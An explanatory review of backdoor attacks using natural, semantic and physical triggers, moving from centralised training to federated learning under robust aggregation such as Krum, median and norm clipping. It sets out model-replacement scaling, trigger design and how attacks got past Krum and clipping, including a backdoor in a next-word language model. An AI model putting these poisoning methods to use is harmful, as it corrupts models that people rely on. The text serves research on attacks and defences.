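# Why backdoor attacks that work in centralised training have been little studied in federated learning under robust aggregation

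## What are backdoors, federated learning and robust aggregation?

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a machine-learning model so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but wrongly, in a way the attacker has chosen, on inputs that contain a particular feature, called the trigger. Most research on these attacks concerns centralised training, where one party holds all the data. Researchers have tried many triggers in that setting, including small squares of pixels and natural triggers, which are things that turn up in real photographs, such as eyeglasses and scarves. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, keep their own data and send a server only the changes that training makes to the model. Many studies also examine backdoors in federated learning, but most of the triggers they use are artificial patterns. Researchers have rarely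 tested natural triggers against robust aggregation, in which the server applies a rule that limits or discards unusual updates. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, describe the behaviour of semantic and physical triggers in that setting as largely unexplored.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Take a classifier that sorts portraits by hair colour, a task that Herath and colleagues use. An attacker who picks sunglasses as the trigger and "blond" as the target class wants a model that labels a grey-haired man correctly when his face is bare and labels him blond once he has sunglasses on. Two measurements describe how well the attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class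 $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered test inputs that the model classifies as } y^*}{\text{all triggered test inputs}}$$

ASR and clean accuracy are each misleading on their own. A model that labelled every portrait "blond" would have an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be so poor that anyone would notice. A clean model can also have an ASR above zero, because it will misclassify some people in sunglasses as "blond".

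Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey, write the attacker's aim as a single optimisation problem. With the notation slightly tidied, the attacker looks for model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x)),\,y^*\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, $D$ the ordinary data, $D_p$ the inputs that the attacker poisons and $\varphi$ the operation that puts the trigger in. The left-hand sum keeps clean accuracy high and the right-hand sum drives up the ASR. The operation $\varphi$ may paste a pattern onto an image. It may also do nothing at all, if the inputs in $D_p$ carry the trigger already, and much of the difference between kinds of trigger comes down to this.

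### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for data such as photographs and typed messages, which sit on people's phones and which their owners may not want to upload. A round begins when the server picks a random fraction $C$ of the $K$ clients and sends them the current model parameters $w_t$. Each of these clients trains the model on its own examples for a few passes and returns either the resulting parameters $w_t^k$ or, what amounts to the same thing, the difference $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$, its update. The server then combines what it has received. Under FedAvg, the standard rule, it takes an average over the selected clients $S_t$ in which each client counts in proportion to the number of examples $|D_k|$ that it holds:

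$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{|D_k|}{\sum_{j\in S_t}|D_j|}\,w_t^k \;=\; w_t+\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{|D_k|}{\sum_{j\in S_t}|D_j|}\,\Delta_k$$

The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. Research on backdoors often replaces these weights with an equal share, $1/n$, for each of $n$ clients. Otherwise, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a malicious client could gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoor attacks and defences, uses equal weights for that reason.

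Each client sends the server only a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. The examples, their labels and the code that ran on the client stay there. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, stress that this is deliberate, because the purpose of federated learning is privacy, and that it leaves the server no way to check how a client produced its update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update, hides even the individual lists, so a rule that compares clients with one another cannot be applied. Experiments on robust aggregation therefore usually assume that the server can read every client's update, as Dao and colleagues do explicitly.

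Honest clients' updates also differ from one another. Client data are usually non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), since one person may photograph dogs and another receipts. If training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's average loss would equal the overall loss in expectation, and honest updates would differ only through sampling noise. McMahan and colleagues instead allow for a client whose local loss is an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Experimenters imitate non-IID data by splitting a standard dataset unevenly, commonly with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven each client's mix of classes is (a smaller $\alpha$ gives more uneven mixes). Alternatively, they use data that are already divided, such as handwriting sorted by writer. These differences make attackers harder to detect, because an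 unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data.

The server selects clients at random each round, so the number of malicious clients among them varies. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that if an attacker controls a fixed fraction of all clients, this number follows a hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Their experiments select 30 of 3,383 clients per round, each holding one person's handwritten digits. An attacker with 3.3% of the clients then has about one client selected per round on average, and an attacker with 0.33% has about one every ten rounds. In rounds with no malicious clients, honest clients keep training the model and may gradually remove the backdoor.

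### Poisoning the data and poisoning the model

An attacker who controls a client can poison its data or its model. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the client's local examples, for instance by adding portraits of people in sunglasses labelled "blond", and then runs the prescribed training. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training itself or the resulting update. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker may choose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, alter the weights before submitting them, use a loss function that trains the model to evade a defence, and change methods from round to round.

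The best-known form of model poisoning is model replacement. Suppose that the attacker has already trained a backdoored model $w^*$, that the server gives $n$ clients equal weight, and that client 1 is the malicious one. The attacker submits the desired change, multiplied by $n$ to cancel the averaging:

$$\Delta_1=n\,(w^*-w_t)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{t+1}=w^*+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\neq 1}\Delta_k$$

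Once the global model has nearly converged, the honest updates are small, so the sum on the right is close to zero and the server's new model is very close to $w^*$. To achieve this, the attacker has to send an update $n$ times as long as the change it wanted.

Model replacement still needs poisoned examples, because $w^*$ has to learn the trigger from them. An attacker can therefore use both forms of poisoning together and, in principle, combine any trigger with any way of shaping the update. Federated learning researchers have given these two choices very unequal attention.

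### Rules for robust aggregation

Several of the rules come from work on Byzantine failures, the name in distributed computing for machines that may send anything whatever, through a fault or through malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging cannot survive even one such machine. Let the server compute any fixed weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i\Delta_i$ with non-zero weights. A malicious client $n$ that knows the other vectors sends

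$$\Delta_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i\Delta_i\Big)$$

and the sum comes out as $U$, for any $U$ the attacker likes. A robust rule therefore has to be non-linear. In what follows $n$ updates arrive in a round and at most $f$ of them are malicious.

The simplest remedies work on one parameter at a time. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two of them. The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter $j$, the middle one of the $n$ proposed values:

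$$g_j=\mathrm{median}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{n,j}\}$$

The trimmed mean discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values for that parameter and averages the remaining set $U_j$:

$$g_j=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{i\in U_j}\Delta_{i,j}$$

If the malicious share exceeds $\beta$, extreme values can remain after trimming. Yin and colleagues' error bounds also require every machine to draw its data from the same distribution (the IID case).

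Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues put forward, compares whole vectors and keeps just one. Each update receives a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server adopts only the update with the lowest score. The score must be restricted to near neighbours because, if it ran over all the updates, two or more colluding clients could beat it. Some would send vectors so remote that the average of all the updates moved far from the honest ones, and another would propose exactly that average, which minimises the total squared distance. The proof for Krum assumes that $2f+2<n$, that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution, and that their spread is small relative to the length of the true gradient.

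Because Krum throws away nearly all the honest work, practitioners prefer Multi-Krum, which averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, a set $S_m$:

$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in S_m}\Delta_i$$

Blanchard and colleagues had described a slower version, in which the server picks one update by Krum, removes it and starts again, and they left the robustness of the one-pass version open. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supply what they believe to be its first proof (their score counts one neighbour more than the original, a difference of no great importance). They measure robustness by a coefficient

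$$\kappa^*=\sup\;\frac{\lVert g-\bar\Delta_H\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_H\rVert^2}$$

in which $H$ is any group of $n-f$ updates that might be the honest ones, $\bar\Delta_H$ is their mean, and the supremum runs over all possible updates and all such groups. No rule can bring $\kappa^*$ below $f/(n-2f)$. The denominator deserves attention: it is the honest clients' own variance, so the distance that an attacker may move the result grows with the diversity of the honest data. And the guarantee concerns distance from the honest mean, not what the model does with a man in sunglasses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2018. Byzantine-tolerant rules, they argued, aim at convergence rather than integrity, and rest on assumptions about client data that are plainly false in federated learning.

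Defences aimed at backdoors start elsewhere. Norm clipping follows directly from model replacement and its over-long updates. The server fixes a bound $M$ and shortens any update that exceeds it:

$$\Delta_i\;\mapsto\;\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2/M)}$$

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clipping threshold $M$ and keeps its updates just within it, so clipping and rejecting oversized updates have the same effect. They also test adding a little Gaussian noise after clipping. Clipping requires that most honest clients' updates are shorter than $M$, but not that the clients resemble one another.

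*FLAME* (2021) combines clustering, clipping and noise. The server drops updates whose direction differs too much from the rest, shortens those that are too long, and adds an amount of noise that the method estimates rather than finds by trial and error. The clustering step is meant to catch only the high-impact malicious updates, and the noise is meant to counter the remaining ones. *DOPA* (2025), a later attack paper, includes FLAME among its defences and sets the minimum cluster size to $n-f$ updates. This assumes that honest clients' updates point in similar enough directions to form one large group.

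In FLTrust, the server collects its own small, clean training set, called the root dataset, and judges the clients' updates against what it learns from that data. According to *FLTrust* (2020), the method tolerates a large fraction of malicious clients, so it needs no honest majority, but it needs root data reasonably close to what honest clients hold. Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantee that motivated federated learning.

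*FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to work without such data. It uses a conditional generative adversarial network, a model that can produce synthetic examples of a requested class, to filter the knowledge in the updates. According to Herath and colleagues, the server extracts what the updates add to the model and excludes the components that appear to belong to a backdoor. Yang and colleagues claim success even when 80% of clients are malicious, so here too the honest clients need not be the majority, but the defence must be able to distinguish new honest knowledge from a backdoor.

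Strictly speaking, FLAME filters updates before aggregation, and Dao and colleagues classify it that way. But Herath and colleagues list it, along with FilterFL, among aggregation rules, and this wider sense of "robust aggregation" is more convenient.

### Kinds of trigger, and two senses of "semantic"

The differences that matter most are whether the trigger occurs naturally and whether the attacker must do anything to the input at test time.

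| Kind of trigger | Example | What the attacker does at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small square of pixels in a corner | Pastes the fixed pattern onto the digital image |
| Optimised | A perturbation computed against the model | Adds the perturbation to the digital image |
| Existing-feature | The colour of a car | Nothing: some inputs have the feature already |
| Added-attribute | Sunglasses that editing software puts on a face | Edits the digital image |
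| Physical | Sunglasses that a person wears before the camera | Changes the scene and leaves the digital image alone |
| Edge-case | Rare natural inputs from the tail of the data distribution | Nothing, beyond finding or waiting for such inputs |

Federated backdoor research specialises in optimised triggers. Two such attacks, A3FL and IBA, adapt the trigger pattern during training, and Dao and colleagues remark that the malicious clients must then coordinate to keep their triggers consistent. Edge-case triggers are easy to confuse with existing-feature triggers, since in both cases $\varphi$ leaves the input unchanged. An existing feature, such as a colour, may be common, in which case honest clients hold correctly labelled examples that work against the backdoor. An edge-case attacker instead chooses inputs so rare that hardly any honest client has them.

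Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the term "semantic" into federated learning for backdoors that work "on *unmodified* digital inputs". Their examples are purple cars, or cars with a racing stripe, that the model classifies as birds. They contrast these with pixel-pattern backdoors, which require altering the image file. Their definition also includes some triggers that count as physical in the table, such as a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns, because these too leave the digital image unmodified.

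Herath and colleagues use "semantic trigger" to mean a trigger that makes sense as part of the picture. They start from a clean portrait and use an image-editing model to add black sunglasses to the face, with matching shading and occlusion, so that the result looks like an ordinary photograph. They describe such triggers as physically realisable, which is plausible for sunglasses, but an edited portrait is still not a photograph of somebody wearing them. Their other trigger, a small blue cap symbol above a stop sign, is closer to a patch than one would expect from the word "semantic".

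A pair of sunglasses can therefore be semantic in the 2018 sense, the 2026 sense or both, depending on how it got into the picture. Herath and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as an example of work with synthetic, patch-style triggers, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues say they focus primarily on semantic backdoors and regard them as strictly more powerful than pixel patterns. The choice of definition also affects how large the gap in the literature appears. If a car's colour counts, federated research had semantic triggers almost from the start but lacks a systematic comparison of them across the robust rules. If only plausible added attributes and real objects count, the gap is much wider.

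## What did research on centralised training find about semantic and physical triggers?

The earliest work on backdoors in neural networks used real objects as triggers, but only as a brief check on attacks built from digital patterns. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays somebody else to train a network, or downloads a trained one, and tests it only by measuring its accuracy on held-out images. The attacker controls the whole training process and may set the parameters by hand. A malicious client in federated learning has similar freedom over its own training. The closest earlier work that Gu and colleagues cite is a poisoning attack on a collaborative system, in which many users submit masked features to a central classifier. That attack worsened the model's performance on ordinary inputs, so a validation test would probably have exposed it.

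### Stickers on road signs, glasses on faces

Gu and colleagues found that a single bright pixel in the corner of an image was enough to trigger a backdoor in a network that classified handwritten digits. They tried all 90 pairs of source and target digit, and in the worst case the network failed to give the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images. Their more realistic test used 8,612 images of American road signs, divided into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They superimposed a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and labelled the altered stop signs "speed limit" in the training data. The trained networks misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower.

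The backdoored networks averaged 87.1% to 90.2% accuracy on clean images, close to the honest network's 90.0%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the network with the bomb trigger. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish road signs, after which the network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph is not enough to estimate how often it would.

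*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip a few labelled photographs into the training set, as an insider on a data-collection team might. Chen, Liu and colleagues attacked a face-recognition network whose dataset held around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto various faces and labelled them all as one target person. Adding 57 of these images to the training set produced an ASR of around 90%.

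The 57 poisoned images are better compared with the target person's own photographs than with the full set of 600,000 images. Each person had fewer than 500 photographs on average, and Chen and colleagues balanced the training by drawing 90 images per person in each pass over the data. The poisoned images therefore presumably made up a noticeable part of what the network learned about the target.

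The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of glasses. To make the poison harder to spot, Chen and colleagues also blended the glasses into the training images at 20% strength and used them at full strength only at test time. With 57 poisoned images, the attack success rate (ASR) was still above 90% for medium-sized purple sunglasses, but 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

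For a physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses, for a total of 50 pictures. To test the attack on one friend, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited faces. The attack needed both kinds of image. With sunglasses, two of the friends reached an ASR of 100% after 40 poisoned images, half of them real photographs, while the other three stayed below 100% even after 200. The attack worked less well with reading glasses, where 80 poisoned images guaranteed an ASR of only 20% for every friend, or success on one of the five test photographs.

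### Hiding the poisoned examples

Both attacks leave visibly mislabelled pictures in the training set. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* how a careful trainer could find them. They poisoned 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and scored every image with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. The 300 images whose labels fit the classifier's predictions worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled.

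Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack puts the trigger only on images that really belong to the target class, so the labels look correct to a human inspector. When they added the trigger to otherwise unchanged images, the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class in ten, even with a quarter of the target class poisoned. A network can already classify such images by their ordinary features, so it has little need to learn the trigger. They therefore distorted each image slightly before adding the trigger, which made it hard for a network to classify but still recognisable to a person. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the better of their two distortion methods achieved an ASR above 50% for half the classes.

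Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training images altogether, so that an inspector would find neither a wrong label nor a suspicious pattern. Take a source image, paste the trigger on it and call the result $\tilde s$. Take also an image $t$ from the target class, and let $h(\cdot)$ be the activations in an intermediate layer of a pre-trained network. The attacker looks for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

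$$\min_z\ \lVert h(z)-h(\tilde s)\rVert_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \lVert z-t\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon$$

The constraint keeps every pixel of $z$ close to $t$, so $z$ looks to a person like an ordinary member of the target class, but to the network it resembles a source image with the trigger on it. When the victim trains a new final layer, the boundary between the classes shifts and images with the trigger fall on the wrong side. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. In a two-class task, a trigger covering less than 2% of the picture reduced accuracy from 98% to 40%, an ASR of about 60%.

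The method depends on a fixed feature extractor. According to *Sleeper Agent* (2021), it does not work on networks trained from scratch. *Sleeper Agent* introduced a hidden-trigger attack that works on such networks, in which the attacker periodically retrains a stand-in model while crafting the poisoned images.

Other researchers disguised the trigger itself. Yunfei Liu and colleagues (2020) used reflections like those in a photograph taken through a window, which a viewer might attribute to the glass. But they made the reflections by image editing, and Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) note in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that the attack may not work in real scenes. WaNet, by Nguyen and Tran (2021), warps the image slightly instead of pasting anything on it. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) describes the warping as imperceptible to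 humans, so the triggered image is meant to pass a visual check.

Input-dependent triggers vary from one image to the next. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version in which the attacker trains a generator to produce a different invisible pattern for each poisoned image. A human inspector would miss these patterns, and a program that searches for a pattern common to all poisoned images should, in principle, miss them too.

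Most of these methods of concealment are meant to fool someone who can inspect the training set. A federated server cannot inspect its clients' data, so a malicious client has less need of them. A hidden trigger is also not necessarily a natural one. Turner and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both activate their backdoors at test time by pasting a patch onto a digital image, so the attacker needs access to the image after it is taken.

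### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues set out to remove that requirement in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), presented in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They found little research on physical triggers and described two earlier examples, the Post-it note on the stop sign and Chen and colleagues' glasses. No public dataset showed the same object on many different people, so they made one.

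Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven cheap objects that served as triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one an outline, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used a phone, indoors and outdoors, and took 3,205 photographs, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one. They then replaced the last layer of three networks already trained on faces and fine-tuned the end of each network to recognise the volunteers. The attacker could add mislabelled photographs to the training data but had no control over the training.

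In the main comparison, poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set. Training used 80% of the clean images, so the set contained roughly 143 poisoned photographs and 428 clean ones. The figures below are averages over the ten volunteers, each of whom served in turn as the target.

| Trigger | ASR, VGG16 | ASR, ResNet50 | ASR, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
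| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

The abstract's description of the attacks as "highly successful" is fair for most of these objects. The claim that every trigger except earrings exceeded 90% is wrong for white tape on DenseNet, and the drop in clean accuracy was not always negligible. Dot stickers lowered it from 99% to 90% on ResNet50 and from 100% to 90% on DenseNet. The test was also easier than Chen and colleagues' in one respect. Wenger and colleagues divided the trigger photographs at random between training and testing, so the network had usually seen the same volunteer wearing the same object, whereas Chen and colleagues tested only on people whose faces the network had never seen.

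Earrings failed as a trigger because of their location, not the object itself, which matters when choosing a natural trigger. Raising the poisoned share to 40% pushed their attack success rate (ASR) to 80%, but clean accuracy fell to 75%. Size did not explain the failure, since the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the decision showed that the network relied on the middle of the face, even when trained on photographs with earrings. Wenger and colleagues then moved the triggers with editing software. Earrings had an ASR of 99% on the face and 69% off it. Moving the bandana off the face reduced its ASR from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses off the face reduced theirs from 99% to 81%.

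The other variations concern how much an attacker needs. In one, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures, let the attacker poison only the volunteers' photographs, and chose a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still reached an ASR of 100%, and the bandana and both tattoos reached at least 97%, but dots fell to 85% and white tape to 68%. This is the closest the study comes to an attacker who, like a malicious client in federated learning, supplies only part of the data.

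In another variation, the attacker had no photographs of people wearing the trigger, so they pasted sunglasses or a bandana onto clean portraits. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated the resulting backdoors about as well as pasted ones did. This gives some support for using edited portraits instead of real photographs in poisoned training data, at least for large objects on the face, but the finished model still needs to be tested with real objects. The backdoors also still worked well when Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added noise, particularly with the two larger objects.

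The study's most cited lesson concerns defences. Wenger and colleagues ran the original code of four of them on models with the six triggers that had worked:

- Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a small change that would send any input to one class. It flagged 60% of the models with dot stickers, 30% with white tape, 10% with sunglasses and none with tattoos or the bandana.
- Activation Clustering looks for training examples that excite unusual neurons. It identified between 41% and 54% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the trigger, and raised false alarms on 58% to 74% of the clean ones.
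- Spectral Signatures searches for statistical outliers in the network's internal representation of the training data. It found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, and retraining without them lowered the ASR by less than two percentage points.
- STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. It caught between 11% and 41% of images with a trigger.

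Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure of Activation Clustering to the use of real objects as triggers. Clean faces and faces with a physical trigger activated overlapping sets of neurons, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. This is probably because a network trained on ordinary photographs already represents objects such as sunglasses, but not random blocks of pixels, which do not occur in natural images. STRIP failed because a bandana fades when one photograph is laid over another, while a bright artificial pattern remains visible.

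The experiment cannot show whether a natural trigger also produces an inconspicuous update in federated learning. All four defences examine training examples, a finished model or its inputs, and none compares the parameter changes that different participants send to a server.

### Triggers that were already in the photographs

Wenger and colleagues feared in 2022 that the effort of taking more than 3,000 portraits would discourage further research, so they looked for physical triggers in existing photographs. ImageNet and Open Images, two large public collections, contain many pictures with more than one object. For example, if jeans appear in some pictures of guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas, they can serve as the trigger. An experimenter can use the pictures without jeans as clean examples and give those with jeans a false label, without staging or editing any photographs.

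The main task is to find objects that appear often enough and with enough different things. Wenger and colleagues built a graph in which each point was an object and each line was labelled with the number of images containing both objects. They ranked possible triggers by how central they were in the graph. For each candidate, they then selected classes that seldom appeared together, because classes that often share an image, such as guitar and motorcycle, could confuse the training. Each class needed at least 200 clean and 50 poisoned images. They excluded triggers such as hands and eyes, which appear so often that they would activate the backdoor by accident. The remaining triggers included jeans, wheels and chairs in Open Images, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet.

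On ten-class problems from Open Images, with 20% of the training data poisoned, the average ASR was 68% and clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues call that loss small, but a user might well notice a drop of seven percentage points. The best network in their comparison, a ResNet with jeans as the trigger, had an ASR of 75%. These results are clearly weaker than those for objects on faces. The setting is also harder, because the jeans vary from picture to picture and may be anywhere in the scene.

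The same four defences did poorly again. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 16% of models, Activation Clustering found about 10% of the poisoned images and STRIP 4%. Spectral Signatures found 65%, but removing those images and retraining reduced the ASR by only four percentage points.

Wenger and colleagues also describe physical triggers beyond classification. Xingshuo Han and colleagues (2022) attacked lane detection for autonomous vehicles. They poisoned the training set with digitally altered images, and real traffic cones activated the backdoor. This agrees with the earlier result on pasted sunglasses. Hua Ma and colleagues (2022) used shop-bought T-shirts as triggers for object detectors. Sarkar and colleagues (2020) tried facial characteristics, including natural expressions, so that the attacker would not need to carry an object.

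### How large the literature is, and what the attacks depend on

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used 20 types of injected backdoor as a guide to look for similar weaknesses in models that nobody had deliberately attacked. They found 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet, with natural counterparts to most of the 20 types. The 20 types are not a complete list, but they give a fair idea of the variety of injected backdoors by November 2022. Such natural weaknesses are another reason to measure a trigger's ASR on a clean model first.

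Physical triggers are a small part of this variety. Herath and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that only a few works study semantic or physical backdoors systematically, typically in centralised training. Their paper *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) concludes from the centralised literature that trigger design strongly affects both the success of a backdoor and the chance of detecting it. In 2023, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* listed how to choose an effective trigger among the fundamental questions still unresolved. Federated researchers therefore had demonstrations to borrow, but no general theory for predicting which natural triggers would still work in federated learning.

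The change of setting is considerable. In the poisoning experiments above, one party trains one model on one pooled dataset, and the poisoned share of that dataset stays fixed throughout. The share can be tiny for an artificial pattern: when Turner and colleagues reproduced the standard patch attack on CIFAR-10, 75 images, or 0.15%, were enough. For objects on faces, Wenger and colleagues put the requirement at 15% to 25%. In federated learning with client datasets of equal size, the corresponding share is

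$$\rho=\frac{f}{n}\,p$$

where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and each poisons a fraction $p$ of its own data. If two clients in ten are malicious and poison half their images, $\rho$ is 10%, which is below the range for faces. That need not defeat the attack. Wenger and colleagues also ran a small test on nine classes of objects, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, and there 10% gave an ASR above 90%. A malicious client can also enlarge or reshape its update. But an ASR of 100% for sunglasses in a pooled dataset is no forecast of their ASR in a federation.

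In the basic centralised attack, each poisoned photograph influences the model's parameters just as a clean one does, unless the trainer removes it beforehand. Under robust aggregation, however, the server may weaken or discard what a malicious client's model has learned about the sunglasses.

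## Which triggers have been tested in federated learning, and against which aggregation rules?

Many federated backdoor attacks use artificial triggers, and researchers who propose new attacks tend to describe the earlier ones that way. According to Herath and colleagues, most existing attacks use synthetic, patch-style triggers, and *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) gives the usual choice as fixed patterns or adversarial perturbations. But some of the earliest and best-known attacks used green cars, people's handwriting and airline liveries. It is less clear whether anyone tested those triggers against a robust rule. Each experiment has to be checked, because a paper may discuss a rule without attacking it, or attack it with one trigger and not another.

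### Green cars and sentences about pasta

Bagdasaryan and colleagues used features already present in CIFAR-10 images as triggers: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of vertically striped walls (12). The attacker wanted the model to label cars with the chosen feature as birds. The server selected ten of the 100 clients per round, and only the attacker held training images with that feature. The attacker trained on all but three of these images, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the ASR on 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped copies of the remaining three. The ASR therefore doesn't show how reliably the model misclassifies other cars with the same feature.

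When one malicious client used model replacement in a single round, the ASR rose to almost 100%, then gradually fell as honest training continued. Poisoned data alone failed to introduce the backdoor in one round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker with 1% of the clients using model replacement did as well as one with 20% using data poisoning. The striped wall worked better as a trigger than the green paint, perhaps because green cars resemble the cars in honest clients' data, so honest updates overwrite the backdoor sooner. All these results are for plain averaging. They also depend on model replacement, which *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

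For comparison with earlier work, Bagdasaryan and colleagues repeated the attack with a pixel pattern. Model replacement installed this backdoor too, but the attacker needed 20,000 clean images instead of 640, because with fewer the model labelled most inputs as birds. Data poisoning with the same pattern left the ASR at 10%, which is the share of birds in the dataset. The first paper on the subject thus covered both kinds of trigger, but only under averaging.

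The second task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts by 83,293 users, each treated as one client. The trigger was the beginning of a sentence. For example, the model had to suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Users type these words without the attacker's help, so this is an existing-feature trigger in text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used these sentences, rather than the cars, for all their main experiments on defences.

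Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack against Krum with 1,000 clients in a round. Honest updates were widely scattered, so the attacker trained a backdoored model close to the current global one and submitted it from every client it controlled. Krum had a high probability of selecting this model even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the clients, and because Krum does not average updates, the attacker did not need to scale its update up. They argued that the same approach would work against Multi-Krum but did not test this. They ran the median only without an attack, and rejected it because next-word prediction accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2%.

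Clipping with added noise hindered the attack more. In rounds of 1,000 clients, the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5% of them, but only for some sentences. Five of the ten sentences dropped out of the experiments that varied the noise because their backdoored models exceeded the clipping bound. Clipping or noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text.

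The wording of a trigger affected how large the malicious update had to be. With "pasta from Astoria is", the update had a norm of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the much rarer word "tastes" halved the norm to 26.7. Clipping would therefore affect two triggers of the same kind quite differently.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the green-car backdoor an easier test and did not report trying it against Krum or the median. An attacker with one or two clients in a round could give its updates an ordinary length and keep the model accurate on clean images. The green cars later became a standard example. *XMAM* (2022), a defence against federated backdoors, lists patch, semantic and edge-case attacks as the three typical threats and uses green cars labelled as birds for the semantic one.

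### The handwriting of chosen people

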